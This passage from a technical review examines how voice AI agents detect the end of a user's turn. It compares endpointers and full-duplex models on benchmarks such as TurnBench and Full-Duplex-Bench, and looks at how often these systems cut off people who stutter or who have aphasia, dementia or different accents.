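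To tell whether a silence is a pause or a gap, the system uses the last two periods, which run from 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead. It compares the total probability of the patterns in which only the user speaks during those periods with the total for those in which only the other party speaks. A similar comparison works while the user is still talking, so the model can predict a change of speaker before the silence begins.

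Earlier models predicted speech in each short period separately. If such a model gave a 50% chance of speech in every period, its output could not distinguish one person talking throughout from two people alternating in implausible fragments. Predicting whole patterns across the periods removes this ambiguity. Ekstedt and Skantze found that this made the model significantly better at forecasting changes of speaker and backchannels, but not at telling a pause from a gap once silence had begun.

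A VAP model receives no explicit information about pitch or rhythm. *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2022) tested VAP models on recordings in which particular features of the voice had been removed or changed, and found that the models had learned to use several of these features anyway. But a model trained on human conversation also learns human habits, such as interrupting. VAP predicts when someone else is likely to speak, which is not always when an agent should.

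*Next-Turn* (2026) describes a related method that predicts only the time until speech next begins and uses that prediction to estimate the probability that the speaker has finished.

### Preparing before the end

Endpoint anticipation predicts the end of a turn early enough for the agent to prepare an answer. Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) developed it for cascaded systems, which otherwise wait for the endpointer before starting a reply (*Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*).

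Every 80 milliseconds, their model predicts whether the user's turn will end within each of several time horizons, which run from 320 to 2,560 milliseconds in steps of 320. It uses the audio of both the user and the agent, without a transcript. A developer chooses one of the horizons and a probability threshold.

When the probability crosses the threshold, the system sends the unfinished transcript to the language model, which writes the first few words of a reply. The synthesiser turns them into audio, which the system stores without playing. If the ordinary endpointer then confirms the end of the turn within the chosen time, the system plays the stored audio at once and continues the reply using the full transcript. If the user keeps talking, the system discards the audio when it next predicts an ending. People similarly plan an answer early and then hold it.

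Udupa and colleagues added the method to Unmute, an open cascaded system, with a horizon of 960 milliseconds. Average response latency fell from 1,195 to 690 milliseconds. Discarded replies amounted to 28.4 percent of the method's maximum possible waste.

The forecasts are often wrong. With a horizon of 640 milliseconds, one setting gave a median warning of the full 640 milliseconds when it succeeded, but it fired too early at least once in 66 percent of turns. A longer horizon and a stricter threshold reduced premature signals to 34 percent of turns and the median warning to 480 milliseconds. A VAP model fired too early about as often as the first setting but gave only 160 milliseconds of warning. It was at some disadvantage because its developers had not trained it to predict endings at fixed horizons. All the forecasts were more reliable in task-based dialogues than in casual telephone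 calls.

The user never hears the discarded replies, so an error rate of 66 percent wastes only computing power here, though it would be intolerable in an endpointer. But if the language model could also issue tool calls while preparing a reply, a wrong forecast might have effects that the system couldn't undo.

### TurnBench's design and results

Most of the figures so far come from different recordings and use different definitions of an error. *TurnBench*, which Jiang and colleagues released in August 2026, tests 14 systems on the same 154 conversations. These last about 30 hours and cover six types of talk: casual, task-oriented, instructional, collaborative, argumentative and storytelling. The speakers sat in separate soundproofed booths, so each voice has its own clean recording. Three people labelled every conversation, and a label counted if at least two chose it and agreed on its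 start and end to within 200 milliseconds. This produced labels for 8,197 ends of turn and 4,254 mid-turn pauses.

Recall is the share of real ends of turn that a system detects within the three-second deadline. The false-positive rate is the share of mid-turn pauses at which the system wrongly declares the turn over. Many systems produce probabilities. For each of these, Jiang and colleagues used 38 of the conversations to find the threshold that detected the most ends of turn while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 10 percent. They then applied that threshold to the other 116 conversations to get the results. The table shows eight of the 14 systems.

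| System | Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loudness threshold | Fires when the channel goes quiet | 0.718 | 0.632 | −117 ms |
| OpenAI, silence mode | Silence timer | 0.955 | 0.525 | 282 ms |
| OpenAI, semantic mode | Timeout set by estimated completeness | 0.303 | 0.018 | 793 ms |
| SmartTurn v3 | Completeness judged from audio | 0.752 | 0.047 | 1,017 ms |
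| Kyutai | Speech recogniser with an end-of-turn predictor | 0.773 | 0.059 | 1,007 ms |
| VAP | Forecast of both speakers | 0.845 | 0.055 | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | Live speech model | 0.657 | 0.022 | 1,234 ms |
| Moshi | Full-duplex model | 0.233 | 0.044 | 702 ms |

The two modes of OpenAI's service differ only in how they detect the end of a turn. The silence mode detected nearly every ending, but it also mistook more than half of the pauses for endings. The semantic mode made that mistake at fewer than one pause in fifty, but it detected less than a third of the endings in time. Some of those misses may have been slow responses, since a timeout longer than three seconds counts as a miss. OpenAI warns that the semantic mode can be slower.

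VAP had the highest recall of the systems that stayed within the limit on false positives, and it was fairly quick. Gemini 3.1 Live rarely spoke during a pause but missed about a third of the endings. Its delay of 1,234 milliseconds is not strictly comparable with the others because the researchers had to put the model into the conversation and time when it began to speak, so the figure includes composing a reply and sending it over the network. In addition, the person on the recording was talking to somebody else and could not react to Gemini.

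In August, Jiang and colleagues concluded that no system was fast, selective and thorough at the same time. That had changed by late November 2026, when their public leaderboard listed 13 outside submissions with higher recall than VAP. OpenYap Turn found 97.8 percent of endings, with a median delay of 298 milliseconds and a false-positive rate of 7.7 percent. Neosapience's Nunchi v2 found 95.9 percent, with a shorter median delay of 254 milliseconds and a false-positive rate of 6.4 percent.

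Almost all of the improvement comes from detecting the ends of turns sooner and more often. All 13 of those systems mistook a larger share of pauses for the end of a turn than VAP did, with false-positive rates between 0.060 and 0.090. The leaderboard ranks systems by recall and disqualifies them only if their false-positive rate exceeds 0.15, so a developer can raise a system's rank by accepting a few more interruptions. That may suit a companion built for casual chat, but a ranking by false positives would be more useful for an agent with permission to spend money.

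### Three pauses in one turn

A false-positive rate applies to a single pause, but a user's turn can contain several. If somebody pauses three times while giving a delivery address, and the system's errors at those pauses are independent, the chance of getting through all three without an interruption is (1 − *f*)³, where *f* is the false-positive rate.

For VAP, that is 0.945³, or about 0.84, so the agent would cut in on about 16 percent of such turns. For OpenAI's silence mode, it is 0.475³, or about 0.11, so the agent would cut in on about 89 percent. The semantic mode would cut in on about 5 percent and OpenYap Turn on about 21 percent.

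Three pauses in a turn are more than usual in *TurnBench*, which has only about one scored pause for every two ends of turn. But three are plausible, since the call-centre turns that Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues used for training averaged 2.1 pauses of at least 400 milliseconds.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because some people pause for longer than others, and an endpointer that misreads one of a person's pauses is likely to misread the next. It would then interrupt fewer turns overall than the assumption implies, but it would interrupt the same users repeatedly, which is a particular problem for people who stammer or speak slowly.

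### Limits of the test

*TurnBench* uses only studio recordings of English conversations between two speakers. Jiang and colleagues point out that a system tuned to English timing might seem slow to a Japanese speaker and pushy to a Danish one, and that real calls have echo, background noise and other people talking. When Bayrak and colleagues tested an older text-based LiveKit detector on their Turkish calls, it scored 0.530, not far above the 0.477 of random guessing, even though Turkish is among its listed languages.

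The speakers were also talking to each other, and pauses between two actors may not match those of a customer talking to an agent. Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues cite evidence that people change their timing and intonation when they know they are talking to a machine.

The thresholds came from conversations recorded in the same way as the test conversations, though with different speakers, and some of the systems had also trained on another 104 hours labelled under the same rules. A company that installs one of these systems in a call centre would have neither advantage. Even a change of speakers can lower a system's score. The Turkish text model's score fell from 0.625 to 0.579 when Bayrak and colleagues tested it on people who were not in its training data.

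The scoring also ignores anything a system does while the speaker is mid-speech, away from a labelled pause or ending, so firing halfway through the word "Boston" would usually not lower an endpointer's score.

Every pause also counts equally, so a system gets one false positive whether it cuts in just before "please" or just before "actually, make that Boston".

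## Speakers whose pauses are misread

An endpointer with a low average error rate can still interrupt some speakers often. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, tested an Apple endpointer at a setting that cut off 3 percent of requests from the general population. At the same setting, it cut off 23.8 percent of requests from 41 people who stutter.

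### Voice assistants and stuttering

Stuttering affects about 1 percent of people. Someone who stutters may repeat sounds or words, stretch a sound, or block, meaning their speech stops, often silently, while they are still trying to say a word.

Lea and colleagues first surveyed 61 people who stutter, 25 of whom said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. Most people who had experienced this thought the assistant had mistaken a pause or block for the end of their request. One described how the problem reinforces itself: "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse."

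The researchers also collected recordings from 91 people, each of whom made up 121 commands for a voice assistant. The figure of 23.8 percent comes from 41 of these people, all with a moderate or severe stutter, so the rate for everyone who stutters is probably lower. Among these 41, the median speaker lost 16.8 percent of their requests, and seven speakers lost more than half.

Apple's endpointer uses a probability threshold to decide when a request is complete. Lea and colleagues used data from the other 50 speakers to calculate three stricter thresholds, intended to cut off only 3 percent of requests from people with a mild, moderate or severe stutter. They then tested each threshold on the group of 41. The delay in the table runs from the end of the request to the moment the system stops listening.

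| Threshold | Requests cut off | Median delay | 95th-percentile delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The first change removed most of the cut-offs and added 1.22 seconds to the median delay. Going from the moderate to the severe threshold added another 0.91 seconds and prevented cut-offs in fewer than two more requests in a hundred. The tests used recordings, so they don't show whether people would speak more easily to an assistant that waited longer, or whether they would tolerate the delay.

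The software is also several years old. Apple's speech recognition made steadily fewer errors on the same recordings between 2017 and 2022, and endpointers may have improved since then too. But *Cripping AI* (2026), drawing on research at the nonprofit AImpower.org, reports that speech systems still often cut off or misunderstand people who stutter. *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) still relies on the 2023 results for figures.

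### Why one threshold does not fit everyone

A silence timer that suits the average speaker will interrupt people whose pauses are longer. If pause lengths follow an exponential distribution, as Raux and Eskenazi assumed, a timer of 1.15 seconds will cut in on 10 percent of pauses for a speaker whose pauses average 500 milliseconds. For a speaker whose pauses average one second, the same timer will cut in on 32 percent. If both speakers pause three times in a turn and the errors are independent, the agent will interrupt the first in 27 percent of turns and the second in 68 percent. To interrupt the second speaker as rarely as the first, the agent would have to wait 2.3 seconds.

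Interruptions are also a bigger burden for people who find speaking physically hard, because they have to repeat their request. In the survey, 59 people answered a question about what kept them from using voice assistants more often, and 13 of them chose the physical effort of speaking. Under Raux and Eskenazi's rule, this extra burden would justify giving these users more time even if their pauses were no longer than average.

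A text model can help when someone blocks in mid-sentence, but if it was trained on fluent speech, its training data will contain few examples like "B-B-Boston", and the speech recogniser may transcribe the words incorrectly. In an example from Lea and colleagues, a speaker asking to add apples to a grocery list repeats the start of "add", and the recogniser produces "had had balls to my grocery list". *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, reports that language models trained on fluent speech over-correct repetitions. Apple's endpointer used the likelihood that each word was the last, and it still cut off nearly a quarter of the requests.

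The recordings suggest that blocks and repetitions cause different errors. Speakers with more blocks lost more requests (a correlation of 0.64). The link was weaker for repeated parts of words (0.44) and not significant for repeated whole words. Transcription errors correlated with repeated parts of words (0.85) but not significantly with blocks. Waiting longer therefore helps when an agent stops listening at a block, but not when it listens to the end and mishears a repetition.

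### Aphasia, dementia and Parkinson's disease

Aphasia is a loss of language, often after a stroke, that can make it hard to find words. *AphaVoice* (2026), which describes a speech synthesiser that imitates people with aphasia, cites research in which silence took up about 61 percent of speech in non-fluent aphasia and 50 percent in a semantic form, compared with 21 percent in healthy speakers. These percentages suggest a standard endpointer would do badly, but they don't show how long individual pauses were. A participant with aphasia in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) found it "very embarrassing to keep people waiting for a long time" while trying to answer. An agent that interrupted at each pause would probably add to that embarrassment.

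Addlesee and Eshghi (2024) report in *You have interrupted me again!* that people with dementia also pause longer and more often than others, and that voice assistants interrupt them. Newer evidence concerns speech recognition more than timing. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) studied 83 older adults who read commands aloud to Amazon's Alexa. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, had an average word error rate of 0.32 for the 25 people with dementia and about 0.12 for the 30 with no impairment.

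The people with dementia spoke more slowly, as expected, but silence took up a smaller share of their recordings. Cohn and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have paused less after the opening word "Alexa". Reading aloud removes the need to plan a sentence or search for a word, so the recordings are a poor guide to how people with dementia pause when they make their own requests. The researchers recommend that assistants wait longer for these users, but did not measure how often an endpointer would cut these users off.

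There is a similar gap in the evidence on Parkinson's disease. Many people with the disease develop dysarthria, difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, and Lea and colleagues expect a more patient endpointer to help those with unpredictable silences. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* (Mills, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on ordinary voice assistants and speech difficulties. Only five studies met its criteria, including a survey of 290 people with Parkinson's and a recognition test with 72 people who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that weakens the muscles. None of the five listed a cut-off rate among its outcome measures. The review was about speech therapy and excluded studies of assistants as accessibility tools, so such figures may exist elsewhere.

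Older people may have the same trouble without any diagnosis. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, a study of Black older adults who used a Google Home speaker, describes a participant with borderline diabetes who asked for information on preventing the disease. The device captured the question only up to the word "information" and replied with general facts about glucose intolerance. Participants began to plan their questions more carefully, which often made them pause more. These accounts can't show how much of the trouble was due to age.

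### Accents and languages

Someone speaking a second language may pause to find a word or end sentences with the intonation of their first language. Either could plausibly mislead an endpointer. Cohn and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognition is less accurate for speakers with certain first languages, but recognition errors are different from cut-offs, and direct evidence on cut-offs is scarce.

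Languages also differ in how they signal that a sentence is complete. Turkish puts the verb last, and much of the evidence is in the suffixes of the final word. Bayrak and colleagues report that removing these suffixes lowered their text model's score by up to 44 percent. Thai has particles that often come at the end of a sentence. *Thai Semantic End-of-Turn Detection for Real-Time Voice Agents* (Popit, Rungseesiripak and colleagues, 2025) adapted text models to Thai with about 59,000 sentences from subtitles. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a small multilingual model improved from 0.622 to 0.866. But the researchers made their unfinished examples by cutting sentences in half, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would handle a speaker who pauses after a complete clause.

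Models that use audio also transfer poorly between languages. Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection*, trained VAP models on English, Mandarin and Japanese and tested how well they predicted, at each silence, whether the same person would continue. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Mandarin | Tested on Japanese |
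| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 79.6 | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| Mandarin | 65.3 | 84.5 | 59.7 |
| Japanese | 64.5 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| All three | 77.2 | 84.6 | 76.5 |

The English model did little better than guessing on Japanese, but a single model trained on all three languages did about as well as the models trained on one language each. Part of the English model's drop in accuracy may come from the type of conversation, since the Japanese recordings were simulated meetings with a travel agent and the others were telephone calls. There was also some evidence that the cues differ between languages, since flattening the pitch lowered accuracy by about two points in Mandarin and Japanese but made no real difference in English.

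English systems don't always interrupt more often in French. Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, built two French versions of Full-Duplex-Bench, one from Canadian telephone calls and one from hotel-booking dialogues in European French. Freeze-Omni, tested as an English system, started talking at 53 percent of pauses in the English test and 54 percent in both French ones. PersonaPlex, another English system, did so at 30 percent of the English pauses, 45 percent of those in the Canadian calls and 23 percent of those in the hotel dialogues. For PersonaPlex, the kind of conversation seems to have mattered at least as much as the language. It did respond to fewer finished turns in French, about 80 percent compared with 94 percent in English. Without testing, a company can't know whether an endpointer will work in a new language.

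### What the remedies cost

If an agent waited longer for everyone, nobody would have to ask for extra time, but Apple's mild-stutter threshold would make replies more than a second slower, even for people who never need it. An agent could instead wait only when the user seems to have more to say. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that can tolerate pauses of up to three seconds but can take the turn after half a second when its models of words and voice both predict that the user has finished. This has little downside when the models are right, but they are most likely to be wrong about people whose speech differs from their training data.

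Lea and colleagues suggest letting users choose from a small set of endpointer options, so that only those who want a longer wait get one. Users have to know the options exist, and one choice may not always suit them, since 40 of the 61 people surveyed said their speech changed from day to day. A setting labelled in seconds would not require anyone to declare a disability. But someone who phones a company's voice agent has no settings page and might have to explain why they need more time, perhaps within earshot of others.

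An agent could instead adapt to each person. The Turkish text model did better on speakers from its training data than on new speakers, which suggests that individual data helps. However, an agent that cuts in after half a second cannot measure how long the pause would have lasted, so it would have to start with long waits and shorten them as it gathered data. Avoiding early errors also matters because Cohn and colleagues cite evidence that people who meet them use a system less even after it improves. Adaptation also raises a privacy problem, because a record of someone's pauses could reveal an undisclosed condition. Addlesee and Eshghi note that researchers have detected dementia from pauses and other disfluencies.

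With push-to-talk, the user holds a button while speaking and releases it at the end, so the agent doesn't have to guess when the user has finished. In the survey, 27 people had a device with this feature, and all of them found it useful. Some said they felt less rushed. But push-to-talk needs a free hand and a device within reach, and it may be difficult for someone with a tremor. A spoken "done" would leave the hands free, but the user would have to remember the word and be able to say it. Wake words such as "Alexa" already cause this difficulty, and 25 of the 61 people said these words worked only sometimes, rarely or never.

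If the agent has already cut in, it can ask for the missing words, for example "A flight to where?" Addlesee and Eshghi found that this worked better than having a language model guess the rest of the interrupted sentence and proceeding as if the user had said it. But asking requires another turn from the user, and it helps only if the agent detects that something is missing. It may not do so when the unfinished request sounds complete, as in "Book me a flight to New York".

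A wait time that users set in seconds, together with a button, looks like the best choice on devices people own, because it doesn't slow anyone else down or require a diagnosis. The case for a longer default wait is strongest for telephone agents, whose callers usually have neither the setting nor the button.

### Cut-off requests that still make sense

A cut-off is most dangerous when the words already heard form a valid command. In one command that Cohn and colleagues used, the speaker asks Alexa for a reminder to feed the dog at 7pm every day. If the speaker paused before "every day" and Alexa stopped listening, it would set a single reminder, and the speaker might not find out until the following evening.

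None of these studies measured how often a cut-off leads to a wrong action. Lea and colleagues came closest when they passed their transcripts to the software that works out what a user wants. That software chose the wrong action for 4.9 percent of requests from people with a mild stutter, 7.3 percent for a moderate stutter and 18.4 percent for a severe one. But these errors came from misheard words, not from cut-offs, and no system carried out the actions. To estimate the danger from an agent that can make bookings or payments, researchers would also need to know what share of cut-off requests still form a valid command, and how often the agent acts on such a command before the user finishes.

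## Response delay and models that listen while they speak

Response latency is the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the agent's. The endpointer's wait is often the largest part, but the agent also needs time to recognise the words, prepare an answer, turn it into sound and send it over a network. Full-duplex models can respond sooner because they don't wait for a separate component to detect the end of the turn, but many also start talking when the user has only paused.

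### Where the time goes

A latency budget sets how long each stage may take. The example below, for a cascaded system, takes its endpoint wait from the sample setting in OpenAI's developer guide. The recognition time is how long Alibaba's speech recogniser Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR takes to produce its first text, as reported in 凤凰网's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型，全线降价最高达95%* (2026). The other figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

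| Stage | Without a tool | With one tool call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endpoint wait | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Speech recognition | 160 ms | 160 ms |
| Language model | 300 ms | 600 ms |
| Tool | None | 1,000 ms |
| Speech synthesis | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Network | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 1,210 ms | 2,510 ms |

When the agent uses a tool, the language model runs twice, once to write the tool call and once to answer from the result. The totals cover only the time up to the first sound of the reply. They assume streaming, in which each stage starts working on partial output from the previous stage, so the synthesiser can speak the first few words while the language model writes the rest.

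The total without a tool is close to the 1,195-millisecond average that Udupa and colleagues measured for the cascaded system Unmute, although other combinations of figures would match it equally well. Even without the endpoint wait, the delay would be 710 milliseconds, and listeners start to suspect an unwelcome answer after about 600.

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, a turn-based speech model, give a better idea of how much the endpointer adds to the delay. In *DuplexSLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the model with two endpoint settings. It replied 0.83 seconds after the user finished when using a short silence timer, and 1.57 seconds after when using OpenAI's semantic mode. The model was the same, so the endpointer probably accounts for nearly all of the 0.74-second difference. The extra time reduced errors on recordings full of hesitations, where the model replied without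 interrupting 96.3 percent of the time with the semantic mode and 79.7 percent with the timer.

Tools can add even more delay. According to Google's developer documentation page *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, the model does not start responding until the application has returned the tool's result. If a flight search takes three seconds, the user hears nothing for at least three seconds. An agent that can talk during the search fills the silence, but the search results don't arrive any sooner. For such an agent, a short response latency describes only the time to the first sound, and the time to a useful answer is a separate measurement.

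### Replacing the endpointer with a clock

A full-duplex model divides the conversation into short steps of equal length. At each step it takes in the newest slice of the user's audio and produces a slice of its own, which may be silence. It starts a turn by producing speech instead of silence, so no other component has to trigger the turn.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) traces how the method developed. A 2022 model called dGSLM learned turn-taking from audio alone, using 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each speaker on a separate channel. Moshi, the best-known early full-duplex model, followed in 2024. It added text to the parallel streams, so at every step it predicts its own words along with short codes for both speakers' audio. Its developers started from a text model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on 7 million hours of audio before moving on to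 recordings of conversations.

Moshi processes audio in steps of 80 milliseconds. A model that works this way must finish each step within 80 milliseconds, or unprocessed audio builds up. If every step took 90 milliseconds, the model would fall behind by an eighth of a second for each second of conversation, and after a minute it would be responding to what the user said 7.5 seconds earlier. The model also has to keep running while nobody is speaking, or it would miss the moment when the user starts.

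These models respond quickly because they frequently decide whether to speak, but this also gives them more chances to start too early. The 600-millisecond pause after "New York" contains seven full steps of 80 milliseconds. If a model independently had a 5 percent chance of starting to speak at each step, it would stay silent through only about 70 percent (0.95⁷) of such pauses. Real steps are not independent, but even a small chance of speaking at each one can add up to frequent interruptions.

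In Moshi, the decision to speak is implicit in the audio it generates, so developers cannot inspect that decision directly. Chen and colleagues made the decision explicit in their own model. While the agent is silent, it can only stay silent or take the floor. During its turn, it can add a word, pause or yield. They kept the language model unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, which took about 30 hours on one processor. On two benchmarks, their model took the floor at a user's pause less often than the open-source full-duplex systems they compared it with.

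### Tool calls on the same clock

Zhang and colleagues' model, DuplexSLA, can also issue tool calls at any of its 160-millisecond steps. At each step, it produces audio and, on a separate action channel, up to ten tokens (short pieces of text). This channel carries tool calls, brief planning notes and labels such as "interrupt" and "backchannel". The model can therefore start playing a song that the user asks for in passing without interrupting its own speech.

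The limit of ten tokens per step keeps each step within 160 milliseconds. Longer tool calls continue over several steps, so a call of 40 tokens takes at least 640 milliseconds to write. In the training data, a new call never interrupts an unfinished one. If the model had begun a search for New York when the user said "Boston", a search for Boston would have to wait until the model finished writing the first call.

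Zhang and colleagues compared DuplexSLA with a cascaded system on 900 spoken requests. DuplexSLA's correct calls came an average of 0.64 seconds after the moment the request required them, compared with 2.77 seconds for the cascade. But it got only 85.6 percent of requests right, compared with 91.3 percent for the cascade. For requests that needed several actions, the figures were 75.0 and 89.3 percent. The paper describes the two systems as matched in accuracy despite this sizeable loss.

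The scoring allows a call to come up to a second early, so a call can count as correct even if it was made before the user finished the request. This matters less for the tools DuplexSLA was built to use, 50 functions for cars and smart homes, than it would for flight bookings, because a user can easily turn the air conditioning back down.

DuplexSLA also replied about 0.3 seconds after the user finished, and it avoided starting early in 93 percent of the recordings with hesitations, compared with 22 percent for PersonaPlex and 11 percent for Freeze-Omni, two open full-duplex models. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model has to learn about pauses explicitly, and they trained theirs on about 36,000 hours of pauses, interruptions and backchannels. They also designed the test, which may favour a model trained for the same situations.

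### GPT-Live and its background model

Learning to listen while speaking can make a model worse at other tasks. In *D2*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted a turn-based speech model, Qwen3-Omni, into a full-duplex one with 80-millisecond steps. Its score on VoiceBench, a test of general abilities, fell from 86.8 to 70.1, and its score on the instruction-following part fell from 80.7 to 37.2. With steps of about a second, the overall score was only slightly higher, at 73.0.

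GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, uses a full-duplex model that handles the conversation and delegates searches, harder reasoning and longer tasks to a text model, initially GPT-5.5. Since September, developers have been able to connect GPT-Live to other background models through OpenAI's API. It can keep talking while the background model works, but stopping its speech does not by itself stop that work.

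Delegation also leaves the hardest reasoning to a model with less information about the user's timing. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) notes that the GPT-Live models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence, and that at launch they had little access to tools except through the models they delegate to. A correction such as "actually, Boston" can therefore change the action only if GPT-Live passes it on in time.

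OpenAI's evaluations provide only limited evidence of how often GPT-Live interrupts. For the launch, OpenAI had people compare it with Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. Participants strongly preferred GPT-Live, including for its turn-taking and handling of interruptions. This preference shows that they found GPT-Live more pleasant to use, but it doesn't measure how often either system cuts in. The system card's evaluations cover harmful content, such as responses about self-harm, and do not measure turn-taking.

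According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, which covers pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels. Because the gain combines all four behaviors, the improvement at pauses could be small. Speak, a language-learning company, found that GPT-Live-1 cut interruptions of its learners by almost 80 percent compared with earlier turn-based systems. That is a large reduction for people who often stop to search for a word, but its practical effect depends on the starting rate. If the old system interrupted half of all turns, the new one would still interrupt about one in ten.

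GPT-Live-1 still offers turn detection to developers who want explicit boundaries. An application could let the model chat freely and use a detected end of turn as one of the conditions for an action.

### Gemini 4 Live and Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live

Google released Gemini 4 Live on December 2, 2026, promising faster and more natural audio (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*). McNeal (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* that response times fell by a factor of more than three. In Google's own tests, the model starts speaking in 0.39 seconds (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation*).

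If that figure is measured from the end of the user's speech, the delay is too short to include a 500-millisecond silence timer. A full-duplex model could respond that fast, but so could a turn-based model with a quick endpointer, so the speed is not enough to identify which design Google used. It also does not measure how often the model starts before the user has finished.

Two days earlier, Alibaba had released Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, a full-duplex model. 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026) describes a design that puts the user's speech and the model's speaking state on a single timeline, so the model works out what to say and when to say it together. If it stops by mistake or cuts in, it can use the context to recover. Like GPT-Live, it passes slow tasks to a background model, and users can change or cancel those tasks while they run. A column on the release, 智能生活手册's *阿里发布全双工语音模型，对AI赛道影响有多大？*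 (2026), puts the limit at four tasks at once.

The model started speaking after 99.16 percent of finished turns and kept talking through 96.94 percent of backchannels. Neither article gives a separate score for pauses. The first figure is hard to interpret without one, because a model that always starts talking would score 100 percent.

### Full-Duplex-Bench and the missing pauses

Lin, Lian and colleagues released the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench in 2025. It plays recorded speech to a model and examines the audio the model returns when the user pauses, finishes, interrupts, or leaves room for a backchannel. Its main measure is the takeover rate, the share of cases in which the model takes the turn. A high rate is good when the user has finished but bad when the user has only paused.

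Chang and colleagues tested their converted models and six others on three of these situations. The table shows some of the results. Its third column gives the share of pauses at which the model did not take the floor.

| Model | Took finished turns | Left pauses alone | Response latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moshi | 100% | 0% | 0.62 s |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 80 ms steps | 99.2% | 21.3% | 0.52 s |
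| PersonaPlex | 99.2% | 31.9% | 0.35 s |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 1,040 ms steps | 100% | 61.6% | 1.38 s |
| LLaMA-Omni 2-D2, 200 ms steps | 99.2% | 78.2% | 0.83 s |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 75.6% | 91.2% | 1.92 s |

Near-perfect turn-taking scores often came with frequent speech during pauses. Moshi took every finished turn but also took over at every pause, so its perfect score doesn't show that it can distinguish the two. The fastest version of Qwen3-Omni-D2 took over at 78.7 percent of pauses. The paper's abstract omits this figure but reports that version's success rates of 99.2 percent at taking turns and 99.5 percent with interruptions.

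The two results don't have to occur together, however. LLaMA-Omni 2-D2 responded after 99.2 percent of finished turns and stayed silent during 78.2 percent of pauses. Its general abilities were well below those of Qwen3-Omni-D2, but its better behavior at pauses may not be the cause, because it started from a different and less capable model.

Chang and colleagues see a trade-off between speed and patience in Qwen3-Omni-D2, which stayed silent during more of the user's pauses when its steps were longer. This may be because longer steps mean fewer decisions about whether to speak, and so fewer chances to start early. But in LLaMA-Omni 2-D2, steps of 100 to 800 milliseconds made no consistent difference, so step length can't be the whole explanation. Training may matter too. The researchers joined complete turns with interruptions, silent gaps or no gap, none of which represented a pause within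 a turn, and taught the models to respond after the user's speech ended. However, one model was far more patient than the other even though both learned from data built this way.

Scores from different versions of the test are also difficult to compare, because how two models rank can depend on the recordings used. Chang and colleagues used synthetic pauses, and PersonaPlex took the turn at 68 percent of them, compared with 31 percent for Freeze-Omni. In the English test that Soltani and Boulianne reported, Freeze-Omni took the turn more often than PersonaPlex.

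### Good timing and finished tasks

A model can take turns well and still fail to do what the user wants. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in the same conversations. Its 278 customer-service tasks involve a shop (114 tasks), an airline (50) and a telephone company (114). A language model plays the customer through a synthetic voice, and the agent has to use tools to change orders, bookings or accounts. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends in the correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information.

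Each task ran in two conditions. In the clean condition, customers had American accents and did not interrupt, and there was no background noise. The realistic condition added varied accents, noise, dropped audio, interruptions, backchannels and remarks to other people. The timing figures in the table come from the realistic condition.

| Provider | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, realistic | Interruptions per 100 user turns | Average reaction time |
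| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 84 | 1.15 s |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 14 | 0.90 s |
| Google | 31% | 26% | 21 | 1.14 s |

The agent that interrupted most also completed the most tasks, though only narrowly. OpenAI's agent was the fastest and interrupted least. It also responded to every user turn, but it correctly ignored only 6 percent of the sounds that called for no response, such as coughs, "mm-hm" and remarks to someone else. (One passage in the paper says that Google interrupted least, which its own table contradicts.)

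GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85 percent of the tasks. Most of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents was present even in clean conditions. The older GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, completed 54 percent in text, close to the best voice agent. This suggests that the voice agents lost more from having little time to think than from handling speech, and supports delegating difficult work to a slower model.

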